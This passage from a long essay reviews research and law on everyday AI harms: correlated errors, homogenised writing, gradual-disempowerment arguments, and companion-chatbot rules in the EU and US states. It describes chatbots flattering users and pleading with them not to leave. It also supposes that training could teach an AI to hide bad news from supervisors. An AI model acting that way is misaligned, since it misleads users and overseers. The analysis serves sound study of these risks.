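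Asking has other drawbacks. When the assistant in Yang's experiment asked people whether they wanted its opinion before it wrote the cancellation letter, only 61% sent one, compared with 88% when it wrote what they had asked for. Some may have been glad of the chance to think again, while others may just have lost momentum. Users could also get into the habit of approving everything without reading it if an agent asks too often.

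An agent's mistakes could also change the life it manages. Suppose the woman turned down several invitations during a busy spring, and her agent infers that she prefers to stay at home. It declines the next few for her, and her friends gradually stop asking. Her calendar now shows that she rarely goes out, which seems to confirm the inference. No one has shown that this happens in practice, but it could happen even if the agent's maker had no commercial interest in her choices. It would also be very hard to detect with the methods used on Claude's conversations, which rely on users expressing regret in what they write, because she can't regret missing a party she didn't know she was invited to.

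## How small individual effects could add up across a society

The effect of many small influences on a society depends heavily on whether they come from one source or many. The woman who accepted two cooler phrases in a colleague's assessment probably did little damage by herself. Other managers also misjudge their staff, some too kindly and others too harshly, and across a large company many of these mistakes cancel out. But if every manager used an assistant that suggested cooler phrases, they would all err in the same direction, and the company's assessments would become harsher overall.

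### Why shared errors don't cancel

Suppose n people each estimate a quantity, such as the percentage of government spending that goes to foreign aid. Their errors have a typical size of s points and are as likely to be too high as too low. The correlation between any two people's errors, r, is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. The variance of the average error, which is the square of its typical size, is then:

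s²(r + (1 − r)/n)

The formula comes from adding up the errors. Each of the n people contributes s² to the variance of the total, and each of the n(n − 1) ordered pairs of people contributes rs². Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average.

If a million people estimate something with typical errors of 10 points, and their errors are independent, their average is off by 10/√1,000,000, or about 0.01 points. If instead they all share one error of about 2 points and each adds a personal error of about 9.8, their errors have a correlation of 0.04, and the average is off by about √(100 × 0.04), or 2 points. Nobody would notice such a correlation in daily life, but it makes the average no better than that of 25 independent people, and asking another million wouldn't improve it.

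An assistant could even make each person's estimate more accurate while making the average of those estimates less accurate. If it halved everyone's typical error to 5 points but raised the correlation between their errors to 0.16, the average would again be off by 2 points instead of 0.01.

Newspapers and school textbooks also give many people the same error, so the problem is older than AI. But a rival newspaper can print a correction, while an assistant makes its suggestions in private and on almost every subject. Competition between assistants would help if they made different errors. If people were split evenly among four assistants whose errors were unrelated, the 2 points would fall to 1.

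Shared errors also affect decisions about individuals. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) summarises research on "algorithmic monoculture", in which many organisations rely on the same model and so make correlated mistakes. Suppose five employers each wrongly reject a good applicant 20% of the time. If they judge independently, all five will reject about one good applicant in 3,000. If they all follow the same model's decisions, all five will reject one in five.

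### Whether AI makes ideas and writing more alike

The best evidence comes from experiments. In *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (Dong and Yakura, 2026), 644 people invented metaphors for experiences such as sitting through a boring class and briefly explained each one. Some worked alone, some received five suggested metaphors from GPT-4o, and some thought of their own metaphor and received suggestions only for the explanation. A program turned each metaphor into a list of numbers, called an embedding, that represents its meaning. The table shows how similar each metaphor was, on average, to the others in its group, with higher numbers meaning more alike.

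| Help from AI | Native English speakers | Non-native speakers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.421 | 0.398 |
| Explanation only | 0.426 | 0.409 |
| Metaphor and explanation | 0.457 | 0.451 |

Metaphors became more alike when AI supplied the ideas, but not detectably when it only helped explain the metaphors. When the researchers compared metaphors and explanations together, responses within each AI group were more alike than those within the group without AI. AI help with wording seems to make style more uniform even when it doesn't change people's ideas.

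Judges who didn't know about the AI also scored entries from people who received its ideas three to four points higher out of 100 for fit and explanation. Each writer gains by taking the suggestions, but readers get a narrower range of metaphors. Using assistants from different companies may not solve this, since Dong and Yakura cite evidence that different models give very similar answers to open-ended questions. Their experiment covered only very short pieces, so it offers little evidence about novels or scientific work.

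*Generative AI and Creativity* (2025) combined the results of earlier research and found that ideas produced with AI were less diverse by 0.86 standard deviations. This is a large effect, but the estimate comes from only six results with 1,017 participants, and the plausible range is 0.40 to 1.33.

Evidence from ordinary writing is harder to interpret. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) describes a study by Sourati and colleagues of 880,000 texts, which found that language models made style more uniform and less complex but left the core content the same. *Do LLMs produce texts with "human-like" lexical diversity?* (2025) cites studies in which people who wrote with ChatGPT used a more varied vocabulary. Both results can be right, because essays could each have a varied vocabulary and still resemble one another.

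Some of the change also began before chatbots. *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* (2026) reports on software trained to guess scientists' native languages from their English papers. Its accuracy score fell by 10 to 12 points over the period studied, but the largest drop came before language models, around when machine translation improved in 2016. Rewriting papers with a language model did remove further traces of the native language.

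### A false alarm on Reddit

It is easy to mismeasure whether people's writing is becoming more alike. An earlier study by Fengming Liu found that comments by conservatives on a Reddit political forum became more alike after ChatGPT appeared. Liu and Shu (2026) re-examined that result using 6.06 million comments in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* and found that it mostly reflected the length of the comments.

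The software Liu used scores longer comments as more alike, whatever they are about. When the researchers cut the same comments to 10 words and then to 150, the longer versions scored as more alike by eight times the supposed effect of ChatGPT. Conservatives' comments had shrunk from an average of 109 words in 2019 to 61 in 2022, then stopped shrinking. The shrinking had made the comments appear increasingly varied, and its end had looked like a turn towards sameness. Replacing every comment with a random one of similar length reproduced 81% of the reported difference between conservatives and liberals.

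Answers on two large technical sites in Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, grew longer after ChatGPT's release, which again made it falsely appear that sameness had increased. After correcting for length, Liu and Shu found no post-ChatGPT increase in sameness among conservatives on Reddit or on the technical sites. They found that conservatives and liberals on Reddit had grown more alike between 2019 and 2022, before ChatGPT existed.

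This is good evidence against a large change on these forums, though the researchers didn't know which comments people had written with AI. It doesn't refute the experiments. Liu and Shu also re-analysed Doshi and Hauser's experiment on 293 short stories and confirmed that stories by people who had seen an AI-generated idea were more alike.

### Whether opinions converge too

Biased writing assistants can shift their users' opinions, and those users may then influence people who don't use AI. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) simulates a social network in which 60% of users let a biased AI alter their posts. Average opinion always moved towards the AI's bias, and furthest when users were almost evenly divided and the AI favoured the smaller side. But the size of the shift depended on how stubborn the simulated users were, and nobody has measured stubbornness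 well in real networks.

Few experiments so far have involved real people. *An Experimental Method to Study Opinion Diffusion in Human-AI Hybrid Societies* (2026) found that an all-human network ended with more varied opinions than an AI-only or mixed network. But the study included only one run each of the human and mixed networks, so the difference could be due to chance.

Convergence can also be welcome. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026) reports that discussion narrowed the gap between the most extreme opinions in each group by 0.56 points when an AI had first helped members reflect, compared with 0.45 after fixed reflection material and 0.37 in the control group. The size of the gap doesn't show whether members understood one another better or the AI steered them all the same way.

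### The argument for gradual disempowerment

Shared errors would matter far more if people also lost the power to correct them. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* that humanity could permanently lose its influence without a sudden AI takeover. Their argument has six premises, each open to objection.

The argument that small individual effects could add up across a society starts from the claim that economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well now, though nothing guarantees this. A sceptic could reply that ordinary people already have little control, since even a large majority of citizens can't reliably get a particular data centre closed. If so, they have less influence to lose, but they could still lose it.

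Kulveit and colleagues then claim that these systems serve people partly because they need them. People vote and choose what to buy, but governments also need taxpayers, soldiers and clerks, who can strike or refuse an order. It is hard to know how much this need protects people, because no society has ever managed without human work. Many countries look after their pensioners, which suggests that votes and laws also give people substantial protection, though pensioners may benefit from having working children who vote.

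On this argument, people will lose this bargaining power if AI does most of the work, and their votes and purchases may count for less as well. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of critical notes, replies that people would still own the companies and machines and receive the income from them, and that governments could tax anything AI systems earned. It concedes that wealth would probably end up in few hands. It may matter little to someone who lives on wages and owns no shares whether she has lost her influence to machines or to shareholders.

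The next premise is that AI will act on existing bad incentives more effectively than people do. For example, a company that profits from compulsive scrolling could use AI to make endless videos tailored to each viewer. According to *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, people would still be the customers, and would copy those who flourish rather than those visibly doing badly. But people can't learn from harm they don't see, and a user harmed by flattery may look and feel well.

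Kulveit and colleagues also expect losses of influence in one area to cause losses in others, as when a company uses its wealth to shape the laws that govern it. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that such scenarios include only feedback that makes things worse, and leave out protest, political conflict and the possibility that countries will take different paths. A slow decline would also give people time to respond. But a company or country that holds back may lose out to one that doesn't, so resistance might have to be coordinated. Backlash isn't necessarily reassuring either, since Jedlička thinks conflict over the expected arrival of advanced AI could itself be hugely disruptive.

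The final premise is that these losses would leave humanity permanently unable to influence its future. But these losses could last a long time without being permanent, and gradual dependence may not lead to disempowerment at all, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* asks why the few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies would lose control if they had truthful AI to warn them. It guesses that, if AI reliably does what people intend, everyone losing power is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by AI with the wrong goals. It adds that handing decisions to AI could be good if the AI really serves people.

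The guess comes from rough notes, but the objection behind it is strong. The argument is more convincing as a warning that most people could lose influence than as a prediction that everyone will.

### What evidence about users can show

Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud helped write both the gradual disempowerment paper and the study of Claude conversations. In the Claude study, Sharma and colleagues suggest how the two kinds of disempowerment might be connected. Before people compete with AI systems working alone, they will probably compete with people who use AI. Suppose novelists who let an assistant choose their themes publish three books a year, and other novelists publish one. If the faster novelists win most of the market, books may express novelists' own values less, even though people are still named as the authors.

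Small distortions could also compound in one person's life. A man who takes an unsuitable job on a chatbot's advice will make his next decisions among the colleagues and opportunities the job gives him. Sharma and colleagues compare this to the way people can lose themselves for decades in a relationship.

Evidence about individual users is most relevant to whether AI exploits people's weaknesses and whether people will notice and resist. It is also relevant to how far votes and purchases express what people want. In the most plausible version of the scenario in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, people choose assistants that play down unwelcome warnings. Ibrahim and colleagues found that many people prefer a flattering chatbot, which gives this some support but falls far short of showing that a population would ignore its own decline.

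The low rates of severe disempowerment potential in Claude conversations neither confirm nor refute the larger argument, because they can't show whether employers will still need human workers, who will own the machines, or whether lost influence could be regained. A woman who never uses a chatbot could still lose her influence because nobody needs her work, while another whom a chatbot flatters every day could remain indispensable to her employer.

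The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh gives everyday harms a more direct role. In her scenario, as Jedlička summarises it, manipulation, surveillance, economic disruption and other harms gradually weaken society until a chain of events makes it collapse. One of the main unknowns in that scenario is how strong the manipulation is, though no study of users can show how much strain a society can bear.

### Whether fear of extinction crowds out everyday harm

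Some critics think talk of extinction distracts from harms AI already causes. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) quotes a *Nature* editorial that urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) takes a milder view, arguing that a single catastrophe is easier to imagine than harm that builds up through daily use, and that both deserve sustained attention.

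Others think everyday harms are minor beside the risk of human extinction. A 1% chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 80 million expected deaths, before counting anyone who might have lived later. The title *Big Bang, Low Bar* refers to the principle that a large enough disaster deserves attention even if it is unlikely. But where the next million dollars should go also depends on how much the money would reduce each harm, which is very hard to estimate for extinction. The essay also suggests that people can care about both.

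In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether worry about existential risk from AI displaces worry about its immediate harms. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and the UK. Each group read five news headlines with short introductions about either AI as a threat to humanity, its immediate harms or its benefits, while a control group read none. All participants then rated different risks.

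Headlines about existential risk made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The headlines didn't consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In the second experiment, people who read them rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a borderline result after correction for the number of tests (p = 0.051). In the larger third experiment, there was a slight change in the opposite direction, which could easily have been due to chance. Every group in that experiment considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

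This is fairly strong evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make the public stop caring about present harms. It is weaker evidence about governments and funders, because they have fixed budgets and can't prioritise every risk the way a survey respondent can rate every risk highly. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the effects on funding, expertise and regulation remain open. Among immediate harms, participants worried most about ones such as bias, misinformation and job losses, so the experiments provide little evidence about concern over flattery or emotional dependence.

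*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) questions another part of the distraction argument, the claim that talk of extinction creates hype and investment. The success of ChatGPT could explain both the investment and the fear. But the paper accepts that technology executives could well distract from present harms when they resist regulation while promising to regulate themselves.

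A third group of researchers sees common causes behind everyday harms and existential risks. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that the harms of present systems could make existential risks worse. For example, a public that can't agree on basic facts may respond badly to a pandemic. The paper proposes such connections but doesn't measure them. Training could be a common cause, since a method that rewards an assistant for pleasing its user might also teach a more capable system to hide bad news from its supervisors.

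Fixing that training could reduce both dangers, but many remedies address only one. Tighter security at biological laboratories could help prevent a pandemic, but a teenager who stays up all night with a companion app needs other remedies, such as an app that doesn't press users to stay when they say goodbye.

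## What product design and law can do

Companies can remove several causes of everyday harm by designing chatbots differently, though this often makes the chatbots somewhat less popular. For example, a companion app could immediately replace its pleading goodbyes with plain ones. In farewell experiments by De Freitas and colleagues, people who got a plain goodbye left up to 80 seconds sooner. That change wouldn't help someone whose assistant flatters her or writes all her essays, because those harms have other causes. Lawmakers have so far concentrated on children, disclosure and severe harm.

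### Franker assistants

Training can probably reduce flattery, as it seems to have done in Claude's relationship advice, but users may not appreciate it. Naveed and Fain instructed a model to put accuracy before agreement, to stay respectful, and to hold its position unless the user offered new evidence or a good reason. People trusted this version less than the ordinary one and found it less respectful and less satisfying. Those who discussed policy with it were more likely to lose some confidence in their opinions, which may be good on a question as open as whether a four-day week should become standard. But they changed their opinions no more often than other participants did. In the writing task, people revised emails such as a complaint about receiving the wrong headphones, and frank feedback didn't make the finished emails detectably better. Most adults can probably write that email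 already, so a harder task might have shown a benefit.

A company could look for that benefit by asking people about its advice again once they have seen the results, and training on those answers too. Suppose the woman who quarrelled with her sister would rate a flattering reply 8 out of 10 that evening and 3 a month later, and a frank reply 6 and then 7. If the developer gives the later rating a weight of w, each reply scores:

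score = (1 − w) × rating that evening + w × rating a month later

The flattering reply scores 8 − 5w and the frank one 6 + w, so training favours the frank reply once w is more than a third. In practice, few users would answer a month later, and some would blame the chatbot for things it didn't cause. The method would also miss some of the worst cases, because people who have come to believe something false may still approve of the conversation that misled them.

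### Hints, first answers and cooler chatbots

The school trial by Bastani and colleagues showed that hints protect learning better than answers do. But a student in a hurry can get the answer from another chatbot, so hints are most likely to work when a teacher supervises their use, or when the student wants to learn and has chosen them in advance.

Designers could also make people write down their own answer before they see the AI's. This gives people some practice at the task, but protects them only weakly against a persuasive mistake. Jones and colleagues had psychology students answer every question alone first, and a model arguing for a wrong answer still changed many of their minds. Feedback looks more promising. Shaw and Nave's participants rejected wrong advice more often when they received feedback and were paid for right answers, though the experiment can't separate the two effects.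 At two minutes a question, someone who asks 20 questions a day would spend 40 minutes writing their own answers first, so this makes sense only for decisions that matter.

Developers can also make chatbots try less to form relationships with users. In the month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues, people were less sad to part from cold versions than from warm ones, and found them about as helpful. The cold versions also became less unpopular over the month, so a company that judged the change after a few days would overestimate how much users dislike it. But warmth had no detectable average effect on emotional or social health, so there is little reason to expect colder chatbots to make most users happier.

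Some kinds of warmth may matter more than others. Ibrahim and colleagues studied why sycophantic conversations left people slightly less satisfied with their social lives. About 41% of the effect was associated with a narrower gap between how well people felt the AI understood them and how well they felt other people did. Feeling understood by the AI did not explain the effect by itself. This is a statistical estimate from one trial, but it suggests that design changes and laws could first target chatbots that claim to understand a user as nobody else can.

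### What companies measure and disclose

Google, Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI have all mentioned manipulation or something close to it in documents about their models, according to Akbulut and colleagues. Google DeepMind has gone further and set a risk threshold. Its Frontier Safety Framework lists capabilities that would make a model dangerous enough to need extra protection. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) describes an "exploratory" addition to that list, covering models that someone could misuse to systematically change beliefs and behaviour in ways that could lead to severe harm.

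The company tested Gemini 3 Pro for this and published its materials so others can repeat the experiments. It plans to study voice, video and AI agents next. But an assistant that flatters a lonely man every evening, with nobody misusing it, would fall well below a threshold for severe harm. Anthropic's count of sycophancy in personal advice comes closer to measuring everyday harm. The two companies' results can't be compared because each chose its own test.

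Companies that merely use AI disclose much less. Saeri and colleagues found that 32 of the world's 100 largest companies acknowledged no AI risk in their public documents. Seventy-one reported some step to reduce AI risks, but rarely in enough detail for the researchers to tell which risk it addressed. Companies that experts held most responsible for a risk were no more likely than others to acknowledge it. A company may be doing more or less to manage its risks than its documents suggest.

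Mandatory reporting can change behaviour. Saeri and colleagues cite a study of British listed companies, which cut their carbon emissions by about 8% relative to European peers after the government required them to publish the figures. Weakened judgement, unlike emissions, has no agreed unit of measurement. But a company that makes companion chatbots could at least publish how often its chatbot responds to a goodbye by pressuring the user to stay, which outside researchers have already measured.

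Disclosure to users seems even weaker, since labels and warnings made no clear difference in the experiments on flattery, writing suggestions and sponsored books. A notice doesn't remove the influence, so the user still has to resist it.

### Article 5 of the EU AI Act

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act lists practices that are illegal whatever safeguards a company adds. It has applied since 2 February 2025, according to *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026). Most of the list concerns other matters, such as social scoring, but the first two clauses deal with manipulation. The first, Article 5(1)(a), bans an AI system only if all of these conditions hold:

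- It uses subliminal techniques, which people can't consciously notice, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
- The aim or the effect is to distort someone's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing her ability to make an informed decision.
- She therefore takes a decision she would not otherwise have taken.
- This causes significant harm to her, to someone else or to a group, or is reasonably likely to.

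Article 5(1)(b) of the EU AI Act bans systems that exploit a person's vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. The ban requires a material distortion of behaviour and significant harm, but the technique need not be hidden or deceptive. Loneliness and grief aren't on the list, though a lawyer might argue that isolation is a social situation.

*Beyond Accuracy* (2025) reports that the Commission's guidelines describe significant harm as significant adverse effects on physical or psychological health, or on financial and economic interests. A student's failure to learn to write doesn't fit easily under any of these. A chatbot that pleads with a user not to leave may well be manipulative and may change what the user does, but losing a minute isn't significant harm. If the same pleading kept a 14-year-old awake until 3 a.m. every night for months, the case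 for significant harm would be much stronger.

The Act's introductory recitals mention harms that accumulate over time, and the clause itself counts harm to groups. That helps when many small harms fall on one person, but it is less clear how the Act applies when they are spread across many people. If a shopping agent steers a million customers into losing $10 each, a court could treat this as one loss of $10 million or as a million trivial losses.

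*Beyond Accuracy* argues that the ban covers only intentional manipulation, and so misses answers that are accurate but misleading. That reading seems too narrow, since the clause covers a system's effects as well as its objectives. But the word "purposefully" may protect a company whose model learned to manipulate people without anyone intending it. *Agentic Relationship Harm* (2026) points out a different gap, where the system helps its user manipulate someone else. For example, a man could use a chatbot to write messages that isolate his girlfriend from her friends.

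Other European laws cover part of what Article 5 leaves out. *Reaching the last mile* (2026), a study of chatbots for patients, notes that the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive bans hidden or misleading commercial influence. A shopping assistant that conceals its commission could break that rule without causing significant harm. European law offers less protection against small biases in political writing. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* argues that EU law is unlikely to prevent them, partly because the duty to label AI-written text applies only when someone publishes it to inform the public on matters of public interest.

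### State laws on companion chatbots

The United States has no federal law on AI systems, according to NPR's *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* (2026), so states have passed their own. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*, compared the laws that twelve states had passed by September 2026. All twelve require companies to tell users that they are talking to an AI and to have a procedure for detecting suicidal statements and referring users to help. *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* (2026) argues that rules of this kind, such as California's and New York's, cover only expressions of suicidal thoughts or self-harm and miss distress that emerges gradually and indirectly.

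New York's first companion chatbot law took effect in November 2025, and California's followed in January 2026. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) defines a companion chatbot as one that gives human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over several interactions. It lets an injured person sue for the greater of actual damages or $1,000 per violation. If a company knows that a user is a minor, its chatbot must suggest a break at least every three hours, but the law doesn't require a reminder for a child who chats for just under three hours every night.

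From July 2027, companies must also report how often they referred users to crisis services. That figure will be hard to interpret, because a rise could mean more distress or better detection.

Both states passed much stricter rules for children in autumn 2026. California's is called Adam's Law, after Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide after confiding in ChatGPT. It replaces the earlier duties towards users known to be minors, according to the official digest in CalMatters' *SB 1119* (2026). The table compares the main rules of Adam's Law with those of New York's new Article 48. The California rules are from National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements*, and the New York rules are from The Indian Express' *How New York’s proposed law restricts AI chatbot interaction with children* and Sheppard's *New York Takes A.I.(m) At AI Chatbots That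 Interact With Kids* (2026).

| | California (Adam's Law) | New York (Article 48) |
|---|---|---|
| Flattery | Reasonable measures against praise or flattery out of proportion to the context | Bans "flattery or sycophancy", without defining either |
| Relationships | Reasonable measures against claims to have feelings, simulated romance and encouraging emotional reliance | Bans claims to have feelings or a personal relationship with the child |
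| Memory | Off by default, with some exceptions from age 16 | No use of health or personal details from earlier sessions |
| Holding attention | By default, one hour at a stretch, two hours a day and no push notifications | No optimising for engagement in ways that override safety guardrails |
| Penalties | Up to $15,000 per affected child for an intentional violation; families can sue over some breaches | Up to $25,000 per violation; only the attorney general can sue |
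| Start | Mostly July 2027 | January 2027 |

These rules address causes of harm that a notice does not. California's rules also cover chatbots that discourage breaks or press a child to buy something to keep the relationship going. Another law in the same package bars some platforms from giving under-16s autoplay or recommended content, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs bills that aim to make social media, AI chatbots safer* (2026). Adults gain far less from these measures than children do.

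A law's effect depends heavily on which chatbots it covers. Colorado's law exempts twelve categories, including products designed primarily for developers or researchers and chatbots in search engines. Critics told NPR that ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini might all claim an exemption, and a person with knowledge of the bill said that Google had worked on it. One of the sponsors defended the exemptions as necessary for commercial uses. The exemptions could leave out most of the people the law is meant for if Americans who turn to AI for company mostly use general assistants, as the British adults in Kirk and colleagues' survey did.

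Tobey and colleagues report that Connecticut forbids offering minors a companion chatbot if it is reasonably foreseeable that the bot "is capable of" certain harmful interactions. A language model can produce almost any text, so a strict court could read this as a ban on offering companion chatbots to minors at all.

### Lawsuits and inquiries

Families and officials have also used older laws. NPR counted at least 75 lawsuits against AI developers over alleged harm from chatbots, and Character.AI settled several in January 2026. By then the Federal Trade Commission had opened an inquiry into chatbots, and 42 attorneys general had warned that "sycophantic and delusional" replies might break consumer protection law, according to Mondaq's *AI Chatbots Face Rising Legal And Legislative Scrutiny*.

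In October 2026 eight states sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT's agreeable design leads it to reinforce dangerous beliefs and that the company misled people about its safety (Geo News, *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge as 8 states allege ChatGPT harms*, 2026). No court has found these claims to be true. The suits followed an $18 billion settlement by Meta over children's safety (Levy, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, 2026), so the sums at stake could be large enough to make a company change its designs.

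It may be easier to prove that a company misled its customers than that its chatbot caused someone's delusion. A court can compare what the company told customers with what it knew, whereas deciding what caused a delusion requires considering what would have happened without the chatbot.

### The case against intervention

One objection to regulating AI companions is that adults are entitled to spend their evenings as they like, and a regulator who thinks someone talks to a companion too much may just have different tastes. This is a strong argument against banning companions or limiting how long adults can use them, but a weak one against stopping companions from pleading with users who say goodbye, because anyone who wants to keep talking still can.

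Most of the new rules apply to children, for whom paternalism is easier to justify, but they also affect adults. Under Adam's Law, a company must establish users' ages or give everyone the child protections. If a company gave everyone the protections, an adult would face the two-hour limit until the company knew she wasn't a child.

Critics also say that strict rules will cut young people off from useful tools. New York's business council made this argument against the state's bill, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill*. Governor Gavin Newsom of California had made a similar argument in 2025 when he vetoed a stricter bill than those he later signed. A California Legislature analysis quotes him as saying that the state can't prepare young people for a future full of AI "by preventing their use of these tools altogether". One reply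 is that a homework assistant can explain algebra without expressing love for the pupil.

It is harder to answer on behalf of a lonely teenager, who may want the companionship itself. Talking to an AI companion has relieved adults' loneliness about as well as talking to a stranger, and New York's law would take some of that comfort away from minors. But comfort doesn't require manipulation, since the wellness app Flourish used no manipulative farewells in De Freitas and colleagues' audit. The main trials of AI companions recruited adults, so they can't show whether the law will prevent more misery among teenagers than it causes.

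The American constitution may limit these laws too. In a case against Character.AI, a judge declined to rule that a chatbot's output was protected speech, according to *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants*, which leaves the question open. American courts are generally suspicious of laws that restrict speech because of its content, as a ban on flattery does. Limits on notifications, session length and memory are probably easier to defend, because they don't depend on what the chatbot says.

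Finally, manipulation and flattery are hard to define. Geo News' *New York passes law restricting children's use of AI chatbots* (2026) reports that an industry group complained of the law's "vague language". The law also bans replies framed as the chatbot's personal opinion, so a pupil who asks whether her essay is good may get an impersonal list of its features. A boy who told the chatbot last week that his father had died might have to explain it again. Justine Gluck, a policy analyst quoted in Boston 25 News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, asks "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins".

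Courts already apply vague words such as "misleading" and "reasonable", and New York's attorney general can issue more detailed rules. Lawmakers could also regulate more specific behaviour. De Freitas and colleagues sorted more than a thousand chatbot replies to users' goodbyes into manipulative and ordinary ones, and an inspector could do the same. But a company can obey a narrow rule and find another way to keep people talking.

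### What users can do themselves

Many chatbots let people save a standing instruction, and one that puts accuracy before agreement is worth trying. In Naveed and Fain's test, such an instruction made the model much more accurate under pressure, but it was long and carefully written, so a single line may help less. A shopper can ask for a comparison table, which in tests made models recommend an overpriced sponsored flight far less often. Someone who wants to learn a skill is better off asking for hints or explanations and doing the work herself.

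Switching a feed to chronological order may not be enough, because people in the experiment on X kept following accounts that the algorithm had led them to. The next step would be to unfollow some of those accounts.

The few Reddit posts on quitting that Shen and colleagues analysed suggest that people who want to cut down on chatbots do better to find a substitute than just to delete the app. For example, someone who spends her evenings in role-play with a chatbot may do better to start writing her own stories than to delete the app and have nothing to fill the time.
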